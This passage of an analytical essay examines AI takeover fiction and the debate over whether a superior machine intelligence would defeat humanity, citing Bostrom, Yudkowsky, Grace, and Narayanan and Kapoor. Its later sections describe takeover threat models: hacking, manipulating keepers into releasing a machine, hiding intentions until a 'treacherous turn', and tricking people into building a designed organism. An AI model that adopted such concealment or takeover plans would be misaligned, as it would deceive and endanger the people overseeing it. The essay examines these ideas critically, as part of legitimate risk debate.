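Then the machine loses because it runs short of electricity. Artillery wrecks much of the power supply, leaving it only enough to heal the dying Evelyn or to upload the virus that will destroy it. It uploads the virus to save a friend whom the attackers are threatening to kill. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Transcendence* argues that Caster must have been complicit in his own death, since "he surely could have figured out a way to survive". The film may intend this, but the critic is also assuming that the smarter side wins, and so explains the defeat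 of a superior intelligence by supposing that it chose to lose.

The same entry calls the film an update of an old plot, best known from Curt Siodmak's *Donovan's Brain* (1942), in which a brain kept alive outside its body develops vast mental powers and tries to dominate people. The idea of a dangerous superior mind therefore predates both Good's paper and the public use of electronic computers. The computer stories of the 1960s added the idea of giving such a mind an official position.

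*The Matrix* fits the pattern least. *The Animatrix*, a set of short films from 2003, tells its history. Governments expel the machines, which found their own city and make goods that human industry can't match. When the human governments attack, the machines have factories and an army. They win by being better than people, though mostly at manufacturing, and they have years of trade in which to prepare.

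### A sample of famous stories

Nine famous titles are a poor sample of science fiction. People remember stories with wars in them, and studios want spectacle from a hundred-million-dollar film. Bostrom calls this kind of distortion *good story bias*, meaning that we overrate the futures that would make a good plot. Three of the nine also come from the years between 1966 and 1984, when audiences already feared nuclear war. Jones, Ellison and Cameron may have chosen missiles because of that fear, whatever they thought about computers.

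Less famous works vary more. In Stanisław Lem's "Lymphater's Formula" (1961), a scientist creates a superhuman intelligence, learns that it will make humanity obsolete, and destroys it. Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, published in the same year as *Colossus*, also has a computer that becomes conscious after people keep giving it more jobs and hardware, but it helps the Moon's colonists win their independence. In the Soviet film *Teens in the Universe* (1974), robots wipe out a population without using weapons. Their task is to improve other robots, and they decide to improve people as well by removing whatever stops them from being happy. The treatment also removes the desire to have children, and the population dies out.

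In a much larger survey, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined about 300 works, some of them non-fiction, and identified four hopes about AI, each with a matching fear. The hope of a life without work, for example, goes with the fear of becoming obsolete. The hope of *dominance*, or using AI to gain power over other people, goes with the fear of an uprising. They argue that whether a future looks like the hope or the fear depends on how far people think they can keep the machine under control.

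That pairing suits Colossus, AM and Skynet well, since governments built all three to gain an advantage over other governments, and in the uprising each machine turns the same weapons against its own side. It suits *Transcendence* less well, because Evelyn wanted her husband back, which belongs with the hope of escaping death. But Cave and Dihal were classifying hopes and fears, so their survey doesn't establish how often the machine already had the weapons when it rebelled. To find out, someone would have to go through the fiction among the 300 works they surveyed and fill in the table's columns for each one.

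## In which stories does something other than intelligence decide the war?

Humans win many of the wars in takeover stories, usually against smarter machines. If those victories were believable, they would be evidence against the assumption that the smarter side wins, so it matters how each machine loses. Some have a flaw or catch a virus, and others lose because machines change sides. In a smaller group of stories, intelligence hardly matters, and the side that makes more weapons wins.

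### A game of checkers with a berserker

Fred Saberhagen's berserkers are crewless warships that a long-dead race built to wipe out its enemies, and they now kill everything alive. *Without a Thought* (Saberhagen, 1963) begins with one that is nearly as wide as New Jersey and has already reduced a colonised planet to dust and steam. Two small human ships are trying to keep it away from the next colonies. Earth's pilots have learned from experience that it takes three ships attacking together to destroy a berserker, and the third is about eight hours away.

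Del Murray, a computer specialist, flies one of the ships with a pet called Newton, who looks like a large dog with an ape's forelegs. Newton can set a control panel to match a picture but can't reason. This matters because the berserker has a beam that takes away the ability to plan from any person or computer for about two hours, and then can't be used again for another two. The first time the berserker uses the beam, Newton ties Del to his chair and works the controls while Del babbles about coloured beads. The berserker could have killed Del then. It may have held back because it believed the ship still had a competent pilot, or because it chooses its tactics at random so that no enemy can predict them.

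The berserker then proposes a game by radio, a simplified kind of checkers. The commander of the other ship guesses that the game is a test. If Del plays like an animal once the beam is on, the berserker will know the beam works and will attack.

Del needs Newton's play to improve over time, because someone who plays perfectly from the start and never changes is plainly not a person. So instead of giving Newton cards with the best move marked for every possible position, he prepares a couple of hundred small boxes, one for each position. On each lid is a diagram with a coloured arrow for every possible move, and inside are six beads of each colour. Newton finds the box that matches the board, takes out a bead without looking, and makes the move of that colour. If he loses, he throws away the beads he used, so the bad moves gradually disappear. Newton loses the first four games, then manages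 a draw, and after a few hours he draws every time. The berserker keeps increasing the power of a beam that was working all along. When the third ship arrives, all three fire and destroy the berserker.

The boxes would work in reality. In 1961 Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker alongside Turing and Good, trained a set of about 300 matchboxes to play noughts and crosses.

Del's trick is very clever, but it only gains time, and the three ships' missiles win the battle. The berserker also lacks superior general intelligence. Saberhagen calls it "half genius, half idiot". It could have exposed Del at once by asking him an ordinary question, because his voice was coming from a tape of phrases such as "Get on with the game".

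In another berserker story, on the website of the publisher Baen, people fight with their conscious minds electrically suppressed so that the subconscious takes over. For forty years, Saberhagen returned to the idea that an apparent weakness of living things is the one thing the machines can't deal with.

### How the other machines lose

In *The Terminator*, John Connor teaches people to storm the wire of Skynet's camps. Skynet keeps some prisoners alive to load bodies, which helps him slightly. In the sequel, the resistance captures a Terminator and reprograms it to protect Connor as a boy. James Cameron never says how many people or robots fought on either side, so viewers can explain the human victory only by courage and leadership.

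Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) takes place thousands of years after a revolt against thinking machines, the Butlerian Jihad, whose name many readers take as a nod to Samuel Butler. According to the glossary, the revolt lasted 93 years and left behind a commandment against making a machine "in the likeness of a human mind". A character explains that people had handed their thinking to machines, which let other men with machines enslave them. Herbert describes no battles, but much of the fighting must have been between human beings, as in *Erewhon*. In a trilogy about the revolt that his son Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson began publishing in 2002, the enemy is a ruling computer mind called Omnius, and the human fleet attacks its planets with nuclear weapons.

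Daniel H. Wilson's *Robopocalypse* (2011) describes a much more detailed campaign. An AI named Archos kills its maker by removing the oxygen from his sealed laboratory. It spreads a virus through the world's robots and tests people's reactions with small attacks, including one in a frozen yogurt shop. Then, at what survivors call Zero Hour, driverless cars run people down, aircraft crash into busy streets and lifts drop their passengers. Like Skynet, Archos attacks with equipment that people had built for their own use.

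The survivors wreck roads and buildings to make travel harder for the robots. Members of the Osage Nation in Oklahoma capture and reprogram walking machines. An English teenager destroys the British Telecom Tower, from which Archos has been jamming satellites, so the scattered groups can talk to one another again. In Japan, a repairman frees his robot companion from Archos's control, and a signal from her frees other humanoid robots.

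At the end of *Robopocalypse*, robotic parasites that take over human bodies stop the human soldiers before they reach Archos's bunker in Alaska. The freed robots, which are immune, go on without them. A girl advises them by radio, using artificial eyes that Archos's surgical machines gave her in a labour camp. One robot disables the antenna Archos uses to command its armies, then destroys Archos's computer.

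Archos could plan Zero Hour, so it ought to have kept a spare antenna and a spare copy of itself. Wilson may have thought so too, because Archos turns out to have survived in the sequel, *Robogenesis* (2014).

In *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003), the humans are losing badly, but they get peace without defeating the machines because the machines need help against a rogue program. By the middle of the film, the machines are inside Zion, the last human city, which they have already destroyed five times. But they can't remove Agent Smith, a program that once policed their simulated world and has now copied himself over everyone in it. Neo, the hero, goes to the machines' city and offers to stop Smith in return for peace. He lets Smith overwrite him too while his real body is connected to the machines, and they destroy Smith through that connection. They then withdraw from Zion and agree to let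 people leave the simulation.

| Story | What stops the machine | Kind of cause | Would a cleverer machine have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first berserker story (1963) | A trick that wins time, then three ships firing together | Hidden flaw, numbers | Yes, with one question |
| *Dune*, backstory (1965) | Ninety-three years of revolt | Numbers, human spirit | Impossible to say |
| *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequel | A leader who teaches prisoners to fight; a reprogrammed robot | Human spirit, a machine ally | Probably |
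| *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003) | A program out of control, and a bargain | Virus | Perhaps, by keeping control of Smith |
| *Robopocalypse* (2011) | Freed robots reach its only computer | Machine allies, hidden flaw | Yes, with a backup |
| *Transcendence* (2014) | A virus made from its own code | Virus | Yes, unless it chose to die |

Most of these defeats are weak evidence against the assumption that the smarter side wins. Its defenders can reply that the machine lost because it did something stupid, and for at least three of the six they would be right. A human victory through greater numbers would be a better objection, because a large army stays large however clever its opponent is. Numbers are also humanity's most obvious real advantage over a new machine. Yet they matter very little in these plots, where a squad of soldiers or one man usually wins the war.

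### Why the heroes get a chance

In a 2002 paper on human extinction, Bostrom described good story bias, the habit of overestimating how likely a future is because it would make a good plot. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which mankind suddenly dies out, with no warning and nothing to take its place. That may be much more probable than heroes driving off an army of robots, but it would be no fun to watch. He suggests correcting for the bias by believing a little more in the boring possibilities and a little less in the exciting ones.

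Correcting for what makes a good story works in both directions. A machine that wakes up and outwits the whole world in a weekend also makes an exciting story, and hardly anyone would pay to see a hostile AI get nowhere because it can't obtain spare parts.

If a machine is vastly superior to its human enemies, the war should be over in the first ten minutes of the film. Writers usually solve this by giving the machine a weakness large enough to make the contest even, and audiences notice. Writing about *Transcendence* in *Vice*, Claire L. Evans called it a folly that a virus based on Caster's source code could defeat him, since such a mind would long ago have rearranged its programming. Caster takes in the virus knowingly, which partly answers her objection, but the film doesn't explain why the virus still works on a mind that has been rewriting itself for two years.

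Yudkowsky and Soares make fun of the convention in *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, another part of the online supplement to their book. They imagine that the dodos of Mauritius made films about the human invasion, in which something had to make up for the humans' guns and steel. Perhaps the invaders' big brains fill them with such existential despair that they freeze at the last minute, and the dodos peck them to death. Real humans had no such weakness to offset their advantages. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an army with machine guns usually beats one without. They concede that there are exceptions, but think these are far more common in stories than in life because people enjoy telling them.

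This seems right as an answer to screenwriters. Audiences want a balanced contest, but that gives us no reason to expect one. Anyone who thinks AI must have a fatal flaw needs to say what the flaw is and why the AI couldn't repair it.

The dodo's extinction is less helpful for judging whether intelligence alone would beat us. Dutch sailors landed on Mauritius in 1598, and the birds were gone within about a century. Most accounts put at least as much blame on the rats, pigs and monkeys that came with the ships and ate the eggs as on hunters. The rats bred quickly and did not need to be clever to do this damage.

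The sailors also arrived with ships, tools and food that the dodos had no part in making. An AI would start out running on computers that people own and electricity that people supply, and that dependence would give people an advantage the dodos lacked. The machine gun is an awkward example for the argument because it is a factory product. Armies with machine guns beat armies without them because they had better weapons, whether or not they had better minds.

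Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that people have factories because they are intelligent, and dodos never built any. That is true, but building factories also took many generations and a lot of iron. The comparison with dodos shows that a gap in ability can be too wide for any plot twist to close. It doesn't show how wide the gap between people and machines would have to be, given what people already own.

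### The better scientists lose

Arthur C. Clarke's "Superiority" (1951) is about bad procurement. A defeated commander writes from prison to explain to a court how he lost a war in space. His side starts with more ships and better weapons than the enemy. After winning an early battle less easily than expected, it appoints a new head of research, Professor-General Norden, who thinks the existing weapons have reached their limits.

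FitzGerald (2014), in *When Superiority Goes Wrong*, an essay for military readers, sets out what follows:

1. Norden's side stops making its old weapons in order to develop an irresistible new one. It arrives late and in small quantities.
2. While it waits, the enemy builds a great many of its inferior weapons. The new weapon works as planned, but the enemy now has too much for it to destroy.
3. Norden's side then tries to automate the management of battles. The enemy adapts quickly and attacks the central points on which the new system depends.
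4. A final invention has such trouble working with everything else that it throws the fleet into disarray, and the war is over within a month.

*Meet Professor Norden Chief of the Research Staff*, a GovLoop blog post for public servants, quotes a passage in which the commander complains of the enemy's "stubborn conservatism and complete lack of imagination". The enemy keeps advancing in old-fashioned, inefficient ships that by now far outnumber the commander's.

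FitzGerald, a defence analyst writing about the Pentagon's plans to stay ahead through new technology, attributes the defeat in "Superiority" to human judgement and warns against blaming the technology or the enemy's cunning. If he is right, the story isn't quite one of production beating intelligence. Norden's side has the better scientists but makes worse decisions, so it is the less intelligent side by the definition that matters in a war. A superintelligence would presumably have kept the old factories running until the new weapon was ready.

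It would still have faced Norden's difficulty. While a factory changes over to a better weapon, it makes fewer of the old ones, and the enemy may attack before the changeover is finished.

### The swarm that didn't need a mind

In Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964), a powerful warship lands on the planet Regis III to look for its sister ship, the *Condor*. The searchers find the *Condor*'s crew dead and learn that something had erased their memories. The planet has fish in its oceans but only machines on land. Some are fixed to the ground like bushes, and others are as small as insects.

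The scientists on board work out that an alien ship left some self-copying machines behind a very long time ago. With nobody to give them orders, the machines fought one another, and the surviving kinds copied themselves with small changes, much as living things do. The simplest machines outlasted the large, clever ones because they ran on sunlight and multiplied faster than any enemy could destroy them.

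A single metal insect is harmless, but when something threatens the insects, they gather into clouds that can climb miles into the air, surround the enemy and produce a magnetic field strong enough to erase a person's memory or scramble a computer. The weapon is so effective because its victims depend on their minds. The warship sends out its most formidable vehicle, the Cyclops, which is controlled by a computer and armed with an antimatter gun. The swarm scrambles the computer, the Cyclops begins to attack its own side, and the crew has to destroy it.

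The swarm can't plan and only reacts. Rohan, the ship's navigator, walks through its territory unharmed because he stays calm and wears a device that hides the electrical activity of his brain. The humans eventually realize that they could win only by wrecking the whole planet, and they leave. Lem's ending is closer to a draw than a conquest, since the swarm couldn't have followed them home. But it is one of the most serious replies in fiction to the idea that the cleverest machines must win, because Lem explains step by step why cleverness took too many resources.

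In the video game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), a swarm of robots does conquer the earth. The businessman Ted Faro sells armies of robots that build copies of themselves, take over enemy machines, and burn plants and animals when they have no other fuel. He makes sure that nobody can break into their controls, not even his own engineers. In 2064 a fault makes one group stop obeying orders. The group treats every attempt to regain control as an attack and begins to consume all living things to grow.

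Elisabet Sobeck, a scientist who once worked for Faro, calculates that computers will take decades to find the shutdown codes, but life on earth has only a little over a year left. She persuades the generals to send soldiers and then armed civilians against the swarm. Most of the fighters believe she is building a weapon to save them, but she is building GAIA, an AI that will break the codes after everyone is dead and then grow new plants, animals and people. GAIA succeeds, so a superior mind does beat the swarm in the end, but only because Sobeck has hidden it underground, where it has enough time to find the codes.

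Better generals would hardly have helped against a swarm that grew like Faro's. Suppose it doubled every month. After fifteen months it would be about 33,000 times its original size. Just to stop the growth, the defenders would have to destroy half of the swarm every month. A brilliant general who raised the monthly losses from a tenth of the swarm to a third would only have slowed its growth. Intelligence would have been most useful in the first few weeks, when half of the swarm was still a small number of robots, or earlier, in reading Faro's designs.

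The swarm depends on its surroundings as much as any army does, and it goes dormant for lack of fuel once it has eaten everything.

### The machines that won at trade

"The Second Renaissance", a two-part film in *The Animatrix* (2003) about the war before *The Matrix*, is the only one of these stories in which machines build their own economy and then use it to fight. A household robot kills its owner, who was about to have it scrapped. Governments order the destruction of robots like it, riots follow, and the surviving machines go into exile and found a city called Zero One.

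Zero One's products are so good that its currency soars while the human nations' currencies collapse. The United Nations approves a blockade of Zero One. Zero One then sends ambassadors to the United Nations with a plan for living together, but the members turn them away. A long nuclear bombardment of Zero One follows.

The bombs do less than the governments expect, because heat and radiation do little harm to machines. Zero One's armies advance in every direction and take one territory after another. The humans then cover the sky with a permanent black cloud to cut off the machines' solar power. Attacking the enemy's energy supply is the shrewdest move anyone makes in the film, but it also ruins the earth for the humans themselves. The machines keep fighting and start using human bodies as a source of power. This makes no engineering sense, because a body gives off no more energy than its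 food contained.

If Zero One has a directing mind, it never appears. Zero One has the advantages a rising industrial country might have, and its workers can also survive a nuclear attack. Intelligence does matter, because its exports, which include better AI, sell on quality. But the machines use their intelligence in manufacturing for years before they use it in war.

The film spends little time on how the exiles become so powerful. They start with no money but somehow acquire land, ore and power stations, and their customers let them grow until they are too strong to stop. A blockade ought to hurt a single city that lives by exporting, but the film never explains why this one is unharmed. The makers had about twenty minutes for the whole war, and may not have cared about these gaps.

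### How often production decides

Stories like these four seem to be rare, although nobody appears to have counted them. In a rough tally of about forty of the best-known takeover stories, from *Erewhon* to the film *The Electric State* (2025), output clearly decides the war in three or four. These are *The Matrix* with its backstory, *Horizon Zero Dawn*, the animated film *9* (2009), in which a machine that makes other machines wipes out humanity, and *R.U.R.*, if a labour force counts as a kind of production.

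"Superiority" and *The Invincible* don't belong in that tally. Clarke's war is between two sides with living commanders, and Lem's humans give up a planet that was never theirs. The tally also relies heavily on English-language films. Including military science fiction, which has always dealt more with supply, might well raise the proportion.

Video games probably also show how production affects a war, because a player who has to gather metal before building a tank learns about it whether or not the designer had a theory. Filmmakers have less patience with the subject. Michael Redstone bought the film rights to *The Invincible* in the late 1960s but couldn't find a producer.

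## Why might a superior mind always win?

Most takeover stories make a poor case for the assumption that the smarter side wins, but the assumption could still be true. In *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, a page of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel in 1914. Wells got the details wrong (his bombs burned for days), but real ones followed about thirty years later. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather ignore fiction and look at the arguments.

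The argument that a superior mind would always win has no single agreed form. The version below combines Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin" (2022) and the book he wrote with Soares.

1. Machines can far exceed human intelligence.
2. Intelligence yields strategy, technology, wealth and persuasion.
3. Speed and copying widen the gap between machines and people quickly.
4. A wide enough gap outweighs any material disadvantage.
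5. The smarter side chooses when the conflict begins.

If all of this is true, a machine that starts with little more than an internet connection will soon be much cleverer than its opponents, will use its cleverness to get whatever it lacks, and won't attack until it is sure of winning. But the argument also depends on the machine's lead being large enough for it to win. A machine could be far cleverer than any person and still not be clever enough to beat eight billion people who own everything.

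### Can a machine be much smarter than a person?

In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk attacking Bostrom's book of the same name, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski states this part of the case fairly. He argues that brains are made of ordinary matter, so ordinary matter can think, and no law of physics stops minds at the human level. Someone who had seen only animals might think nothing could outrun a cheetah. Evolution could never have produced a motorcycle directly, but it produced people, who built motorcycles that are faster than cheetahs.

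In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Within about a day, it had surpassed everything people had worked out about Go over many centuries. So a machine's ability need not stop at the human level.

Kevin Kelly (2017), a founding editor of *Wired*, argues that we can't rank minds on a single scale because intelligence has many dimensions, which makes "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it has hidden several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly also asks why the limit of intelligence couldn't be roughly where we already are. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, likewise expect AI to be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, in patterns we don't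 see in people.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, replies with a joke. In 2017 Ben Garfinkel and colleagues used arguments like Kelly's to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size, like intelligence, has many dimensions, and a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is longer than a man but thinner. Yet people can see that a jumbo jet is larger than a person without settling what "larger" means.

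The joke refutes the claim that "smarter" means nothing, but it is less effective against the claim that machines' abilities will be uneven. A jet is longer, wider and heavier than a person, whereas a machine might be brilliant at planning and hopeless at noticing that someone is lying to it. In a war, one bad weakness could be enough to lose, as it was for Saberhagen's berserker. On the other hand, a machine could be worse than us at things that don't matter in a war and still win.

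A machine could probably outdo us by more at some tasks than at others. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, calls this room for improvement "headroom" in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). There is none in noughts and crosses, because an adult already plays it perfectly, and very little in the design of forks. Nor can a machine do much better at predicting systems in which small errors grow. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, starting with knowledge a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only about ten days, and that accuracy has to come from instruments. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall but says it isn't obvious.

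### From intelligence to power

Bostrom gives the fullest account of how a clever machine would become powerful. He lists six tasks that matter for gaining power and says a system that excels sufficiently at one has the corresponding *cognitive superpower*. The table lists the six tasks and their uses, and adds what each would need besides thought.

| Superpower | What a machine could do with it | What it would need besides thought |
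|---|---|---|
| Improving intelligence | Design better versions of itself | Computers |
| Strategy | Plan for distant goals and outmanoeuvre opponents | Information about the world |
| Social manipulation | Recruit helpers, or talk its keepers into releasing it | People who will listen |
| Hacking | Steal money and computing power, or take over equipment | Networks with flaws in them |
| Technology research | Invent weapons and tools of surveillance | Laboratories, materials and time for tests |
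| Economic productivity | Earn the money to buy everything else | Customers, and some way to hold property |

The first superpower matters most, because Bostrom thinks that a machine that had it could use it to acquire the other five.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that a more capable machine must be a more powerful one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and say that people can and should stay in control of it. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they think we should worry about power, not intelligence. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an essay on the dispute, explains that people who fear superintelligence tend to assume that greater capability will bring greater power. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and laws decide how much power a capable machine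 gets. Asimov's Machines, for example, could run the world only because managers acted on their advice.

Some evidence about people suggests that the smarter side need not win. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, which is useful but far from enough to take over the world. She adds that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. An AI might gain even less than a person from the same intelligence, since it can't vote, its owners collect its earnings, and employers have reason to distrust it.

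### What made us stronger than chimpanzees?

Defenders of the assumption usually compare us with chimpanzees, our closest relatives. Chimpanzees' brains are about a third the size of ours, and their survival now depends more on our decisions than on their own. If a modest difference in brains gave us that much power over them, a machine as far above us as we are above chimpanzees ought to be able to do as it likes with us.

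David Chapman, a writer with a doctorate in AI, disputes the history in his online book *Better without AI*. He says humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Their power grew in the last few thousand years, apparently because knowledge accumulated over generations, while their innate intelligence stayed much the same. The Industrial Revolution almost certainly didn't happen because people were born cleverer.

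Chapman overstates the case a little. Long before farming, people had fire and spears, had reached Australia, and had probably helped wipe out many of its largest animals. Chimpanzees did nothing comparable. But there were only a few million people when farming began, and the steep part of the rise came later, without any change in the brain that would explain it.

Grace makes a similar point with two imaginary people. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can have drinks sent from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from the discoveries of millions of other people and from living among people who trade with him. Even now, someone twice as clever as Bob doesn't get technology that is twice as good, but mostly buys a somewhat larger share of the same technology. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand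 people several years to build the atomic bomb, even with the famously brilliant John von Neumann working on it.

If culture made us powerful, though, AI starts with a great deal of it. A modern system has learned from more human writing than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, and its copies can share what they learn much faster than parents can teach children. Grace concedes that AI systems will probably beat people easily at both absorbing our accumulated knowledge and coordinating with one another. She doubts only that all of this knowledge is on the internet, because some of it exists in habits, working relationships, and factories whose owners couldn't explain how every part works.

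The history of our species is weak evidence that one very clever machine would overpower us. It is better evidence that a large society of clever machines could, if they had tools and materials as well as ideas. Stone Age people took many thousands of years to build up their tools, and whether an AI could acquire tools faster by taking over ours depends partly on supply chains.

### What thought alone did in 2026

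In 2026 an AI model from OpenAI disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, the branch of mathematics that studies arrangements of points, lines and shapes. Other recent systems have found new proofs for problems that people had worked on for years.

These results strongly support the claim that machines can outthink us at tasks that require only thinking. A proof needs no laboratory, and another computer can check it. Cryptography links thinking more closely to power, because codes protect money, messages and the controls of machinery. A machine that secretly broke the codes now in use could gain a great deal before anyone replaced them.

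Physical work may behave differently, because designing a drug or an engine is only the first step. The geometry result also illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction. The model settled an open mathematical question but owns and controls nothing more as a result, though OpenAI presumably benefits.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They expect AI not to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Both skills would help a machine trying to conquer humanity. They think trained teams with simple tools already forecast almost as well as possible, because the remaining errors are due to chance. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. It suggests that in 1980 Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits,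 and researchers have since found amateurs who forecast much better.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that by 2026 language models forecast better than the typical member of the public but worse than the best human forecasters, and it projected that they would match the best in 2027. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion by having people debate either a person or the language model GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in about 64% of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. That is impressive, but changing someone's mind in a short debate is much easier than talking a guard into opening a door.

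### What thinking can't find out

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the gap between machines and people to widen fast once it opens. Throughout recorded history, people improved their engineering while their brains stayed the same. Machines already run faster than brains, and once AI can improve itself, the machinery that does the thinking will improve too.

Kelly replies that thinking is only one part of finding things out. He uses "thinkism" for the fallacy that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and anyone studying how cells age would have to wait for cells to age. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real thing only because they leave something out, and researchers can learn whether the omission matters only by comparing the simulation with the real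 thing.

Parts of Kelly's essay are outdated, including his confidence that AI wasn't improving quickly, but this objection still holds up. If experiments take up half of a ten-year project, it would still take at least five years even if the thinking were instant.

Yudkowsky believes that a superior mind would need far fewer experiments than we do. In his 2008 essay "That Alien Message", he claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. It might, but it would need better instruments to choose between Einstein's theory and Newton's. The two differ by less than one part in a billion near the earth's surface, and no webcam could detect that. Astronomers had to photograph stars during an eclipse in 1919 to test the two theories.

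Once enough experiments have been done, thought can sometimes replace a great many more. Biologists used to spend months or years working out the shape of a single protein. Since 2020, the program AlphaFold has predicted most shapes in minutes, having learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky assumes that this kind of ability can go much further. His machine designs proteins by thought alone, emails the DNA sequences to a company that makes them to order, and pays somebody to mix the contents of the parcel or tricks them into it. The contents then assemble themselves into microscopic factories. The design would have to work after very little testing, and no invention of comparable difficulty has ever done so.

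Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads can have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some with only ten or twenty hours of practice, so development was slow because the machines learned poorly, not because of a law of nature. This is a fair reply, although teenagers have also had sixteen years of experience watching things move.

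In the guide to their essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that a machine can't remove most of the limits on its power by improving its own design, because those limits lie outside the machine. Grace says technology has always helped improve technology, so a feedback loop doesn't by itself mean an explosion. The evidence so far suggests that machines will widen the gap fastest in software, mathematics and hacking, where tests take seconds, and more slowly in biology and manufacturing. A machine trying to win quickly would therefore do better to take over things that already exist than to invent new ones.

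### Does a wide enough gap beat everything?

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compares a conflict with a superintelligence to a game of chess against a far stronger player. You can be sure that you will lose, but you can't say which moves will beat you, because if you could, you would be as good as your opponent. So nobody should feel safe merely because they can't think of a way for an AI to win.

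The comparison with chess is a reply to people who want a detailed account of how a machine would win before they will worry. But chess players normally start with equal pieces, so for contests where one side starts with more, the better comparison is chess played at odds, in which one player starts with fewer pieces.

In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently powerful mind that can affect the world even through a fairly narrow channel, such as an internet connection, will not find it hard to gain overpowering abilities that don't depend on human infrastructure. He adds that we might not see the defeat coming, because a superintelligence might exploit regularities in nature, or in human minds, that we haven't discovered. Similarly, people in the thirteenth century couldn't have told from the exact design of an air conditioner why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies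 on laws of physics they didn't know.

This is a good argument that a superior mind would surprise us, but a weaker one that it would win, because people in the thirteenth century couldn't have built an air conditioner even with the design in their hands. They had no refrigerant, electric motors or power stations. A modern engineer stranded among them would have known a great deal that they didn't, but still couldn't have built one.

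Grace looks for cases in which the smarter side has taken over and finds fewer than one might expect. Elephants, for example, are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. She asks us to imagine that David owns more and Charlotte is smarter. Grace knows of no reason to believe that intelligence in particular wins out over other advantages, though many people assume that Charlotte will later have more control. We could just as well expect David to use what he has to get more.

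Believers can say, as they do about generals, that Charlotte and David are too close in intelligence for the difference to matter. Grace doubts that people are so alike, citing chess ratings. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart, while an amateur is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random. By those rough figures, human skill covers a large part of the whole scale, so if intelligence mattered much more than everything else, we should already see that among people.

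Cegłowski makes a related point with sillier examples. Even Einstein would have had to use force to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. In 1932 the Australian army used machine guns against emus that were eating farmers' wheat, and gave up when the birds scattered. The emus won mostly because the army had little interest in a long campaign. Two years later the government offered a bounty, and hunters collected more than 57,000 bounties in six months. Humans did beat the emus, but they needed money, ammunition and many hunters as well as intelligence.

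Grace also suggests testing the whole argument by replacing "AI" with "corporation" throughout. Corporations pursue goals that don't quite match ours, and a large company can do things that no single person could. Yet few people expect corporations to wipe us out. If that is because corporations consist of people, or aren't smart enough, then anyone making the argument about AI has to say so and show that AI is different. The history of corporations is less comforting, though. By the early nineteenth century the East India Company, a business with shareholders, had an army of more than 200,000 men and controlled much of India. It taxed land, and most of its soldiers were Indian.

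Grace thinks that the amount of machine thought matters as much as its quality. All the world's AI systems together probably couldn't take over if they were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million of today's human civilizations. This seems right, and some gap in capability is almost certainly wide enough for the smarter side to win, but nobody has shown that the first superintelligence, or even the tenth, would have an advantage anywhere near that large.

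### Who chooses the moment?

Bostrom thinks that a clever machine would hide its intentions while it was weak, cooperating to gain more freedom, and then strike without warning once it was strong enough. He calls this change the *treacherous turn*. In the scenario that Cegłowski quotes, the machine secretly spreads tiny factories across the globe, and they all begin producing nerve gas or miniature missiles at once, so people have no chance to mobilise. If Bostrom is right, we could learn almost nothing about a machine's intentions from its good behaviour, since a friendly machine and a hostile one waiting for its chance would act the same way.

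But waiting is risky for a machine too. AI companies replace their systems every few months, and a machine's replacement may have different goals. A rival AI may move first. Researchers can use the time to look inside the machine and test it in situations it mistakes for real opportunities, and if thousands of copies are all pretending, a mistake by one could expose them all. The most useful preparations, such as building factories, are also the hardest to hide. A machine under this pressure might have to strike before it was ready, with a fair chance of losing, or give up the idea.

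Some machines might have no reason to wait. Grace points out that only goals about the distant future make it worth seizing the world first. For example, a person who cares only about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time raising money for better chess lessons.

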